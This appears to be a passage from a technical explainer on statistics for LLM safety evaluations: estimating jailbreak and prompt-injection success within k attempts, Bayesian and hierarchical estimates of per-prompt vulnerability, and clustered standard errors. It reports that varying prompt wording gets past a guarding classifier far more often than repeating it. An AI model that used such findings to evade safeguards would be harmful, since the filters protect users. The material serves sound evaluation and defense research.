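Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives prompt injection success rates for stated numbers of attempts, and the growth in these rates suggests how vulnerability is spread across targets. If attempts were independent and every target were equally vulnerable, Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.4% for one attempt would become 3.9% for 10 attempts and 5.8% for 15. The reported rates of 3.6% and 4.8% are not far below these, so the successes probably came from many slightly weak targets rather than a few very weak ones. Success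 rates within k attempts need a margin of error as much as average rates do.

Like the any-success rate, pass@k assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how much this assumption raises the success rate of Codex-S, an OpenAI model that writes programs. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of problems. When they instead picked the program with the highest average token probability, without running the tests, it worked for 44.5% of problems.

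### Deriving the estimator

For one prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. Since θ is unknown, the evaluator has to estimate pass@k from c successes in n responses. The simplest method is to draw exactly k responses and check whether any is a success. Chen and colleagues credit this method to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and point out that its variance can be high. They introduced the now-standard estimator, which uses more than k responses. In their tests, they drew 200 responses to each of 164 programming problems and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

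The estimator for one prompt is:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a prompt with 2 successes in 10 responses and a budget of 5 attempts. Suppose the attacker's five attempts are a random five of the ten responses already drawn:

1. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five responses from ten.
2. Eight of the ten responses are refusals, so C(8, 5) = 56 of those groups contain no success.
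3. The chance that a random group has no success is 56/252, or 22%.
4. The chance that it has at least one is 78%.

If fewer than k of a prompt's responses are refusals, every group of k responses contains a success, so the estimate is 100%. This happens for Model A's prompts with eight successes.

The numbers in the formula soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the ratio and multiplying it out one term at a time. In the example, the chance of picking five refusals in a row is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, which is again 22%.

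The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. The responses are independent and each fails with probability 1 − θ, so the responses in any particular group of five, such as the first five, all fail with probability (1 − θ)⁵. The estimator averages over all 252 groups of five, and since the expected value is the same for each group, the average has that expected value too. The overlap between groups affects only the variance.

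Chen and colleagues prove the result algebraically. The probability of i successes in n responses is C(n, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and the share of groups without a success is then C(n − i, k) / C(n, k). Because C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), the product of the two is:

(1 − θ)ᵏ × C(n − k, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ

Everything after (1 − θ)ᵏ is the probability of i successes in n − k responses. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all values of i, so the expected share of groups without a success is (1 − θ)ᵏ.

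The argument requires n to be at least k, since a group of 20 can't be drawn from ten responses. When k is larger than n, an evaluator has to fit a statistical model of how θ varies across prompts. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, recommend such a model only in that case. When k was no larger than n, estimators that count groups were more accurate than their fitted model in all six comparisons on mathematics and science benchmarks.

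### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

A shortcut that avoids the counting is to replace θ with the observed share c/n, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. For 2 successes in 10 responses and k = 5, this gives 0.67 instead of 0.78. The lower figure is exactly right if θ is 20%, but the evaluator doesn't know θ, and a prompt with θ = 20% often gives more or fewer than two successes. The table shows each method's estimate in these cases, where the true pass@5 is 67.2%.

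| Successes in 10 | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 or more | 12.1% | 97.6% to 100% | 92.2% to 100% |
| Average over all cases | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

The shortcut's estimate is too low on average because the curve of 1 − (1 − θ)⁵ flattens as θ rises. One success too many raises the estimate by 16 points, while one too few lowers it by 26. Chen and colleagues also explain the bias in terms of sampling. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing k of the n responses with replacement, so it can count the same refusal twice, whereas a real attacker gets a new response each time.

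In a safety evaluation, this bias makes a model look safer than it is, especially when the evaluator draws few responses. For θ = 20% and k = 5, the shortcut averages 52% with 5 responses, 59% with 10 and 66% with 50. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias also differs between models. At k = 5, the shortcut gives 16.7% for Model A, about 1 point below the unbiased estimate, and 33.0% for Model B, about 5 points below.

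### The average rate and any-success rate as special cases

With k = 1, the estimator becomes 1 − (n − c)/n, which is c/n, so pass@1 is the average rate. With k = n, the only possible group is the full set of responses. The estimate is then 0 for a prompt without successes and 1 for any other, so averaging over prompts gives the any-success rate. Other values of k fall between these two:

| k | Model A | Model B |
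|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 60.0% |

Model A's rate levels off early because half of its weak prompts succeed almost immediately and 80 prompts had no successes. Model B's rate is still rising at ten attempts.

At k = 5, Model A's 10 prompts with two successes score 0.778 each and its 10 prompts with eight successes score 1 each, so its pass@5 is (10 × 0.778 + 10 × 1) / 100, or 17.8%. Model B's 40 prompts with one success score 0.5 each and its 20 prompts with three successes score 0.917 each, so its pass@5 is (40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.917) / 100, or 38.3%.

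An evaluator can calculate the standard error by treating each prompt's estimate as a single observation, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. The standard deviation of the 100 estimates is 0.361 for Model A and 0.350 for Model B. Dividing by √100 gives standard errors of 3.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals are 10.7% to 24.8% for A and 31.5% to 45.2% for B. As with the any-success rate, these intervals for the wider population of prompts need no correction for clustering.

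The evaluator has to apply the estimator to each prompt before averaging. Applying it to all 1,000 responses pooled would give about 41% for both models.

### How many responses to draw

Drawing more responses than k makes the estimate for each prompt more precise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the exact variance for one prompt:

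variance = sum over r from 1 to k of wᵣ × [(1 − θ)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − θ)²ᵏ]

The weight wᵣ = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k share exactly r responses. Groups that share responses tend to have the same result, so averaging over them removes less noise. When n = k, there is only one group, and the formula reduces to the variance of a single yes-or-no result. As n grows, two groups of k share fewer responses on average, and the variance falls.

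For a prompt with θ = 20% and k = 5, the standard error is 47 percentage points with 5 responses, 29 with 10, 19 with 20 and 12 with 50. In practice the evaluator has to substitute c/n for θ in the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this gives a misleading standard error of zero for a prompt with no successes.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, recommends setting n between two and four times k. For a benchmark of 164 problems, it gives a worst-case margin of error of 5.0 points when n is twice k and 3.4 points when n is four times k. With only 30 problems, the margin is 7.9 points even when n is four times k.

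Those margins cover only randomness in the responses, so they suit a fixed-prompt interval. If the observed shares for Models A and B were the true probabilities, this randomness would give pass@5 a standard error of 0.9 points for A and 2.3 for B. Drawing more responses would reduce both, but even with unlimited responses to each of the 100 prompts, the standard error for the wider population of prompts would stay above 3 points for both models. For a claim about that population, 2k responses per prompt are therefore enough here, and any remaining budget is better spent on new prompts.

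### What counts as an attempt

In the simplest case, an attempt is a new response to the same text. The estimator assumes that the n responses to a prompt are drawn independently. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a use of the formula that set n to the number of test cases a single program had to pass. A program is one attempt regardless of how many tests it is run on. Likewise, a response with ten harmful statements is still one attempt. Ten turns of one conversation are not ten attempts either, because each turn depends on the earlier ones.

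An attempt can also be a newly varied prompt. If an attacker changes the wording at random each time, θ becomes the chance that a fresh variation gets a harmful response, averaged over the possible variations. The estimator still works as long as the evaluator also draws a new variation for each response. But the result then applies to an attacker who varies the prompt rather than one who repeats it, and their success rates can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 100 behaviors against a classifier that guarded Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating a fixed text succeeded on 13 behaviors, while varying the text succeeded on 57. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same text, it will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once, so the attacker has another chance only by changing the prompt.

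Sometimes the attacker has a fixed list of k wordings of a request and tries each one once. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) gives an unbiased estimator for the equivalent problem of k different coding agents each making one attempt at a task. The evaluator multiplies the wordings' failure rates together and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose three wordings get 0, 2 and 5 successes in 10 responses each. The estimated chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is 1 − 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. An attacker who picked one of the wordings at random for each attempt would succeed at least once about 55% of the time.

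Neither formula applies to attacks that rewrite the prompt after each refusal. For those, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search several times and count how often it succeeds within k attempts.

An agent's attempt can affect the next one by leaving behind changes, such as an edited file or a database entry. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test environment for business tasks that resets everything before each attempt, because pass@k is unreliable if attempts share any state. In this environment, Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 89.35% within 20 attempts. The same precaution applies to malicious tasks.

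The evaluator should also report the model settings, including temperature, because the temperature at which attacks are most likely to succeed can depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, where more varied responses help. If attackers can set the temperature, testing only at a low temperature may understate pass@k for large k.

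### Checking that the attempts differ

Zhang and colleagues found an easily missed mistake in their own evaluation. One of their attacks sent exactly the same text every time, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The model did generate 100 responses per behavior, but they differed only through small numerical effects in the server, so they amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

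This mistake hides the effect of retrying. If all ten responses to a prompt are copies of one another, c can only be 0 or 10, and the estimator gives the same estimate for every k. The evaluator would see a flat curve and might conclude that repeated attempts don't help an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking for duplicates by counting the distinct responses to each prompt, taking the median over prompts, and dividing it by n, the number of responses drawn per prompt. A value near 1 means that nearly all the responses were different, and a value near 1/n means that they were nearly all copies. In the main results of the corrected experiment, the value was between 0.97 and 1.00.

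They advise treating a low value as a warning, not an error. A filter that blocks a request may return the same standard refusal every time, so identical responses can mean the defense is working. A high value doesn't prove independence, since responses can differ in wording even when a shared factor, such as a leftover file, has decided the outcome for all of them.

### Does pass@k rank models unreliably?

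Pass@k has spread from programming to mathematics and to safety tests such as red teaming. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should stop using it to rank models, because the rankings are unstable with few responses per prompt. They propose a Bayesian score, which combines the observed results with a starting assumption about each model's success probabilities. If that assumption favors no value over another, the score puts models in the same order as their average success rate does.

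Their experiment compared 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 responses per problem. The reference was the ranking of models by average rate over all 80 responses. They resampled the results 100,000 times and recorded how many responses per problem each method needed before its ranking matched the reference and stayed that way. On the HMMT tournament problems, their score needed 44.2 responses on average and pass@k needed about 69.5. On the BrUMO tournament problems, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On two sets from the AIME competition, pass@k often failed to settle on the reference ranking within 80 responses.

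A defender of pass@k can reply that this reference ranking is based on a different quantity, the average rate. The experiment shows how quickly pass@k recovers that ranking, not how quickly it settles on its own long-run ranking. Models A and B have the same average rate, so an evaluator who took the average as the truth would have to treat the gap between 17.8% and 38.3% at k = 5 as an error, even though that gap is the result that matters when an attacker has five attempts.

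Milletarì and Kundu also stress that success on one attempt and success within k attempts measure different things. They compared two versions of Qwen3.8-27B on the 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The version with extra training did better on single attempts in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. They attribute this to the training making the model more reliable on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

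The reply doesn't solve the problem of noise. As Hariri and colleagues say, pass@k has a high variance when k is close to n, and a ranking based on pass@8 from ten responses deserves little trust. Milletarì and Kundu have since provided an exact formula for the variance of pass@k, which answers Hariri and colleagues' objection that there was none. Hariri and colleagues also advise declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap, but this is stricter than necessary for models tested on the same prompts.

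Evaluators who switched to the average rate would still need many responses to rank models with close scores. In a simulation with 30 questions, Hariri and colleagues gave two artificial models true average rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. Even with their own score, they needed about 199 responses per question to rank the two correctly 95% of the time.

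## Reporting how success probability varies from prompt to prompt

Pass@k distinguishes Model A from Model B, but only for a stated number of attempts. Evaluators could instead report how θ varies across the prompts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek object to the usual simple average because it collapses differences between tasks and between runs into one number.

The main argument for reporting the spread is that every other rate follows from it, whereas an average of 10% fits both models.

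An average can also hide changes that matter to users. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, extra training raised the average completion rate on 104 banking support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of these falls were probably due to chance, because only 46 of the 97 changes, up or down, were statistically significant.

A list of 100 probabilities is too long for most decisions, so evaluators usually condense it, for example into the highest θ or the number of prompts above a threshold. Plotting the observed shares would exaggerate the differences between prompts, because these shares vary more than θ does. If all of Model B's prompts had θ = 10%, about 35 of the 100 would have no success in ten responses, and Model B actually has 40 such prompts. The standard deviation of the observed shares is 24 percentage points for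 Model A and 11 for Model B. Subtracting the variance that comes from drawing only ten responses leaves a standard deviation of about 23 points for A and 6 for B.

### Estimating θ for one prompt

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of θ are plausible before the evaluator sees any responses. The data then turn the prior into a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterward. For yes-or-no results, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, in which the probability density of θ is proportional to:

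θᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹

The evaluator chooses α and β. With α = β = 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With α = β = 0.5, the prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1.

The chance of c successes in n responses is proportional to θᶜ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᶜ. Multiplying this by the prior gives another Beta distribution, so the update only requires addition:

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + c, β + n − c)

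The posterior mean is (α + c) / (α + β + n), so the prior acts like α + β extra responses, of which α were successes.

With a uniform prior, a prompt with 8 successes in 10 responses has the posterior Beta(9, 3). Its mean is 75%, and its middle 95%, called a credible interval, runs from 48% to 94%. If the prior is right, θ lies inside this interval with 95% probability, but such intervals would not necessarily contain θ in 95% of repeated evaluations.

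### Intervals for any summary of the prompts

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, the first version of the paper by Kher and colleagues, combine the posteriors of all prompts to get an interval for any summary of them:

1. Draw one value of θ from each prompt's posterior.
2. Calculate the summary from these values, such as their mean, their maximum or the number above 50%.
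3. Repeat both steps many times (Longjohn and colleagues use 10,000 draws).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The set of prompts stays the same throughout, so this is a fixed-prompt interval.

With uniform priors, the number of prompts that succeed more than half the time is between 8 and 12 for Model A and between 0 and 6 for Model B.

The highest θ among Model A's prompts has an interval from 82% to 97%, although no prompt had an observed share above 80%. Ten prompts tied at 80%, and each could have a true θ well above or below that, so the highest of the ten is likely to be above it. The interval describes whichever prompt has the highest θ, so an evaluator shouldn't apply it to any particular one of the ten.

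### Testing refusals on JailbreakBench

Longjohn and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. They counted refusals instead of successes, so the lowest refusal probability in their results corresponds to the attacker's highest success probability. They gave each prompt a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior because they expected the model to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or almost never.

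With one greedy response per prompt, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. With 50 sampled responses per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, so repeated sampling revealed about four more unreliable prompts.

The posterior for the lowest refusal probability was concentrated near zero, so there was at least one harmful prompt that the model almost never refused. Such a prompt barely changes the average success rate, because one prompt that always succeeds adds only 1 percentage point to the average over 100 prompts. Under this prior, a prompt with no refusals in 50 responses would have an estimated refusal probability of about 1%.

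Ten responses per prompt were too few to show that the model reliably refused the other prompts. When the model refuses a prompt in all 10 responses, there is still a 31% chance under this prior that its refusal probability is below 95%. With 50 refusals in 50 responses, that chance falls to about 2%. The estimated number of reliably refused prompts was therefore much lower after 10 responses than after 50.

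### When adaptive sampling saves responses

Some prompts need fewer responses than others. If an evaluator wants to know which prompts succeed more than half the time, a prompt with no successes in ten responses is almost certainly below that threshold, while one with five successes needs more responses. Longjohn and colleagues tested an adaptive method that, after every response, chooses the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold.

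When the threshold was a refusal probability of 95%, this method had no clear advantage on JailbreakBench over giving every prompt the same number of responses. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, and it took many responses to confirm that each prompt's refusal probability was above such a high threshold. The method could therefore save responses on only a few prompts.

The 2026 version of the paper repeated the test with other thresholds. The adaptive method matched the accuracy of equal sampling at 50 responses per prompt with 54% fewer responses when the threshold was 80%, and 84% fewer when it was 50%. At a threshold of 90%, the adaptive method never both reached and maintained that accuracy.

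Savings were more consistent in tests of agents, whose success rates varied more between tasks. Savings ranged from 40% to 67% on GAIA, which tests web research and reasoning, and from 20% to 53% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. But the researchers measured accuracy as the distance from the estimate that all the collected responses would give. By that measure, equal sampling had 3.4 times the error of adaptive sampling with ten responses per task on GAIA. The ratio was only 1.1 when they compared the estimates with a simple count of the tasks whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold.

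Adaptive sampling also makes the number of responses depend on earlier results, which can bias the observed success shares, as stopping at the first success does. Evaluators can calculate an unbiased average success rate from an initial round in which every prompt gets the same number of responses.

### How the prior distorts mostly safe results

Uniform priors give a poor estimate of Model A's average rate. The posterior mean for a prompt is (c + 1)/12, which is 8.3% for each of the 80 prompts with no successes, 25% for those with two and 75% for those with eight. The estimated average is then:

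(80 × 8.3% + 10 × 25% + 10 × 75%) / 100 = 16.7%

The data contain 100 successes in 1,000 responses, and the priors in effect add 100 successes in 200 responses. The 95% credible interval for the average runs from 15.0% to 18.4%, which excludes the observed 10%. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 10%, because each new prompt has its own prior.

Model B's estimated average is also 16.7%. When models have the same number of responses per prompt, uniform priors shift their averages by the same formula, so their ranking doesn't change. The Bayesian score that Hariri and colleagues propose can therefore rank models correctly even when it overstates how often they fail. The shift is also small when rates are close to 50%. Longjohn and colleagues reported an average only for a comparison of two models' answers, where one model won about half the time, so the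 shift there was small.

The prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) reduces the problem but still puts Model A's average at 13.6%. The prior can have a larger effect on counts of prompts above a threshold, especially when the threshold is near 0% or 100%. The 2026 paper tried five priors on JailbreakBench, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). With 100 prompts and five responses per prompt, the error in the estimated number of prompts above the 95% refusal threshold was about 60 prompts larger with the worst prior than with the best.

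With only five responses to a prompt, the estimated chance that its refusal probability is above 95% depends mostly on the prior. If all five responses are refusals, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a 26% chance, while a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives an 89% chance.

### Learning a shared prior from all the prompts

With independent priors, the estimate of θ for each prompt doesn't use evidence from the other prompts. If 80 of 100 prompts had no successes, another prompt with no successes probably has a very low θ. A hierarchical model uses this evidence by treating each θ as a draw from a shared distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the prompts and uses it as the prior for each one.

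Tironi and colleagues estimate the shared distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the α and β that make the observed success counts most probable. They can also combine up to four Beta distributions, choosing the number with a statistical criterion that penalizes complexity. For Model A, fitting a single Beta distribution gives α of about 0.06 and β of about 0.67. This prior has most of its weight near zero and a little near one. The next table shows how this prior changes the results.

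| Prior for Model A | Estimated θ after 0 successes in 10 | Average rate | Expected number of prompts with θ above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 16.7% | 65 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 13.6% | 44 |
| Learned from all 100 prompts | 0.6% | 9.9% | 22 |

The learned prior gives a fixed-prompt interval of 8.8% to 11.0% for the average. This interval is slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the fitted α and β as exact. Tironi and colleagues' intervals include the uncertainty in α and β, and they describe a wider population of tasks. On a mathematics test with only 30 tasks and five responses per task, their intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, and all of them contained the value from 80 responses per task. The researchers tested the method only on reasoning benchmarks, not on safety evaluations.

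With the learned prior, the same results also lead to different estimates of θ for each model. A prompt with no successes in ten responses has an estimated θ of 0.6% for Model A but about 7% for Model B. Model B's prompts seem to have similar values of θ, so ten refusals on one prompt are more likely to be luck than they are for Model A.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute describe a more general approach in *HiBayES* and provide software for it. Their statistical models can include several levels, such as repeated responses to a prompt, prompts within a topic and topics within a benchmark. The models use partial pooling, which means that each group's estimate combines its own results with those of similar groups and relies more on the other groups when it has little data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for evaluations with fewer than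 20 data points, where they consider conventional tests such as the t-test unreliable.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared the approach with others on question-answering and agent benchmarks. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two models appear to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results, accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, its estimates of how reasoning effort affected performance were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical models' estimates.

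Hierarchical models take more work than a simple average. Luettgau and colleagues note that the evaluator has to specify the model, choose priors for its top level and check that the fitting procedure has converged. They also see having to choose priors as an advantage, because it makes the evaluator's assumptions explicit.

### When prompts should not share a prior

Partial pooling can make a dangerous prompt look safer. Model B's 20 most vulnerable prompts each had three successes in ten responses, but the learned prior lowers their estimated θ from 30% to about 16%. This is reasonable if the prompts are of the same kind, since the highest success counts are probably partly due to chance. It's a mistake if one of them is about a topic that the model handles much worse than the others.

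If all of Larsen's harmful prompts shared one prior, the high compliance rate on prompts about copyrighted material would raise the estimates for unrelated requests that the model reliably refuses. Giving each topic its own prior reduces this problem.

Evaluators don't always know how to group the prompts. In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) use a model that groups similar prompts and shares information within each group. It identifies similar prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. They used the model to compare how vulnerable two types of language model, Transformer and Mamba, are to prompt injection. Some differences became less certain once they accounted for variation in the responses, but they still found notably greater vulnerability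 for some attacks.

In a revised version of the paper, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), the model learns the number of groups from the embeddings. The groups matched human judgments of which prompts were independent. On tests of resistance to attack, Llewellyn and Gray report average errors 4% to 73% lower with this model. Because this range is wide, an evaluator can't assume that grouping will help much on a new set of prompts. Angell and colleagues' rewritten queries also showed that similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar θ.

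### Counting a prompt only if every response succeeds

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations of it give a harmful result, the opposite of the any-success rule. They argue that a prompt that succeeds once in ten attempts should not get the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

For a prompt with success probability θ, the chance that all k attempts succeed is θᵏ. Agent researchers average this over tasks and call the result pass^k. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of prompts that always succeed.

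Milletarì and Kundu give the unbiased estimator for one prompt, which is the share of groups of k responses that contain only successes:

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimated probability that all k responses succeed averages 6.4% for Model A and 1.3% for Model B at k = 2, and 2.2% for A and 0% for B at k = 5. Model A looks worse by this measure, although Model B looks worse by pass@k. Replacing θ with c/n gives (c/n)ᵏ, which is too high on average. For Model A at k = 5, it gives 3.3% instead of 2.2%. The same substitution makes pass@k too low on average.

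The every-response rule measures how dependable an attack is. Dependability matters to a researcher who claims that others can reproduce a jailbreak, or to an attacker whose plan fails if the model refuses any one of several steps. The rule is the wrong measure for harms where one success is enough.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attack methods on open models. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. They conclude that a single evaluation overstates an attack's success, which is true if success means working every time, but not if it is measured by the average rate.

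Their results also provide less evidence about the models' consistency than the rule might suggest. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate no longer fell as they required more verdicts. The fall therefore came from the judge changing its verdicts, not from the models refusing on some attempts and complying on others.

An evaluator can also apply the rule to refusals, counting a prompt as safe only if the model refuses all k times. If every response is either a refusal or a success, the resulting rate is 1 minus pass@k. At k = 5, this rate is 82.2% for Model A and 61.7% for Model B.

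## How repeated responses change the effective sample size

Model A's 1,000 responses estimate its average rate about as precisely as single responses to 154 different prompts would. The ten responses to each prompt share that prompt's θ, so each additional response adds little information about how the model handles requests like those in the test. Model B's 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 742 single responses to different prompts, because its θ varies much less across prompts.

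These figures apply only to the average rate, since the intervals for the any-success rate and pass@k need no such correction.

### Variance between and within prompts

The correction starts from Miller's split of the variance into the between-prompt variance, which is the variance of θ, and the within-prompt variance, which is the average of θ(1 − θ). With n responses to each of M prompts, the two parts combine as follows:

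variance of the average rate = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / n) / M

Unlike extra responses, extra prompts shrink both parts.

An evaluator can estimate the two parts from the table of results:

1. For each prompt, multiply the share of successes by the share of failures.
2. Average these products over the prompts and multiply by n/(n − 1), which corrects for having only n responses. The result is the within-prompt variance.
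3. Calculate the variance of the observed shares across prompts.
4. Subtract the within-prompt variance divided by n. The remainder is the between-prompt variance.

Model A has a within-prompt variance of 0.0356 and a between-prompt variance of 0.0550. For Model B, the values are 0.0867 and 0.0035. The standard error of the average rate is therefore 2.42 percentage points for Model A, calculated as √((0.0550 + 0.00356) / 100), and 1.10 points for Model B. The pooled calculation, which treats all 1,000 responses as independent, gives 0.95 points for both.

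An evaluator who needs only the standard error does not have to separate the two sources of variation. The observed shares already reflect both, so dividing their standard deviation by √M is enough. Model A's 100 shares have a standard deviation of 24.2 points, and dividing by 10 gives 2.42 again. Miller recommends this calculation for repeated answers.

For groups of related questions, Miller gives a more general formula for the clustered standard error. If there are N results in total, s is one result and s̄ is their mean, the formula is:

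clustered variance = pooled variance + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum includes every pair of different results in the same cluster and counts each pair in both orders. For Model A, two successes on the same prompt add 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum, while a success and a failure subtract 0.09. The sum is positive when results in a cluster tend to agree, which increases the standard error, and close to zero when they are unrelated. For Model A's table, this formula gives a standard error of 2.41 points. The simpler method gives 2.42 only because it divides by M − 1 instead of M.

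### The design effect

The design effect goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965. For repeated responses, it depends on n and on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

If the responses were independent, the variance of the average would be the sum of the two parts divided by the number of responses, M × n. Dividing the true variance by this amount and simplifying gives:

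design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

effective sample size = M × n / design effect

The effective sample size equals the total number of responses when ρ is 0. It falls to the number of prompts when ρ is 1, because all the responses to a prompt agree.

Model A has a ρ of 0.61. After one success on a prompt, its next response to the same prompt succeeds about 64% of the time, compared with 10% for a response to a random prompt. Model B has a ρ of about 0.04, and its success rate after one success on the same prompt is 13%.

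| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled standard error | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
| Clustered standard error | 2.42 points | 1.10 points |
| Design effect | 6.5 | 1.35 |
| Effective sample size | 154 | 742 |
| 95% interval for the wider population | 5.3% to 14.7% | 7.8% to 12.2% |

The width of an interval grows with the square root of the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Model A's design effect of 6.5 makes it about two and a half times as wide. If prompts have different numbers of responses, the same paper recommends using the average number in the formula as a reasonable approximation.

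The effective sample size describes precision and shouldn't replace the actual counts in every calculation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against entering it into an exact binomial interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a method that models the clustering directly.

### Design effects in published evaluations

Corrections of this size are common in real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by reusing 350 prompts across model versions and safety settings. The paper calculated its published intervals as if all responses were independent, but acknowledges that the effective sample size was only about 1,716 and that the intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. In *Who Gets Named* (2026),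 a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered 120 prompts five times each.

Miller measured the effect of a different kind of clustering, in which several questions share a source. DROP has many questions about each passage of text, RACE-H has many about each passage from school reading exams, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The clustered standard errors were 3.05, 1.10 and 1.88 times as large as the unclustered ones, respectively. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects in the table.

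| Evaluation | Results | Clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini sycophancy audit | 8,830 | 350 prompts | 5.15 | 1,716 |
| Naming of individuals | 2,400 | 120 prompts | 5.90 | 407 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | about 710 |

At temperature 0, repeated responses can add almost nothing to the effective sample size. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested the cultural values of language models with 225 scenarios and ran most models 30 times on each. Because the answers hardly varied, treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The researchers instead calculated one share per scenario. They identify this mistake as "pseudoreplication", or counting repeated measurements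 of one unit as if they came from separate units.

*DeflectBench* shows how strongly responses can agree even at temperature 1. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to deflect 80 claims with rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking the person who made the claim. Each claim appeared in 15 prompt templates, which made 1,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. GPT-5.5 gave the following numbers of refusals:

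| Refusals in five responses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 44.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 48.4% |

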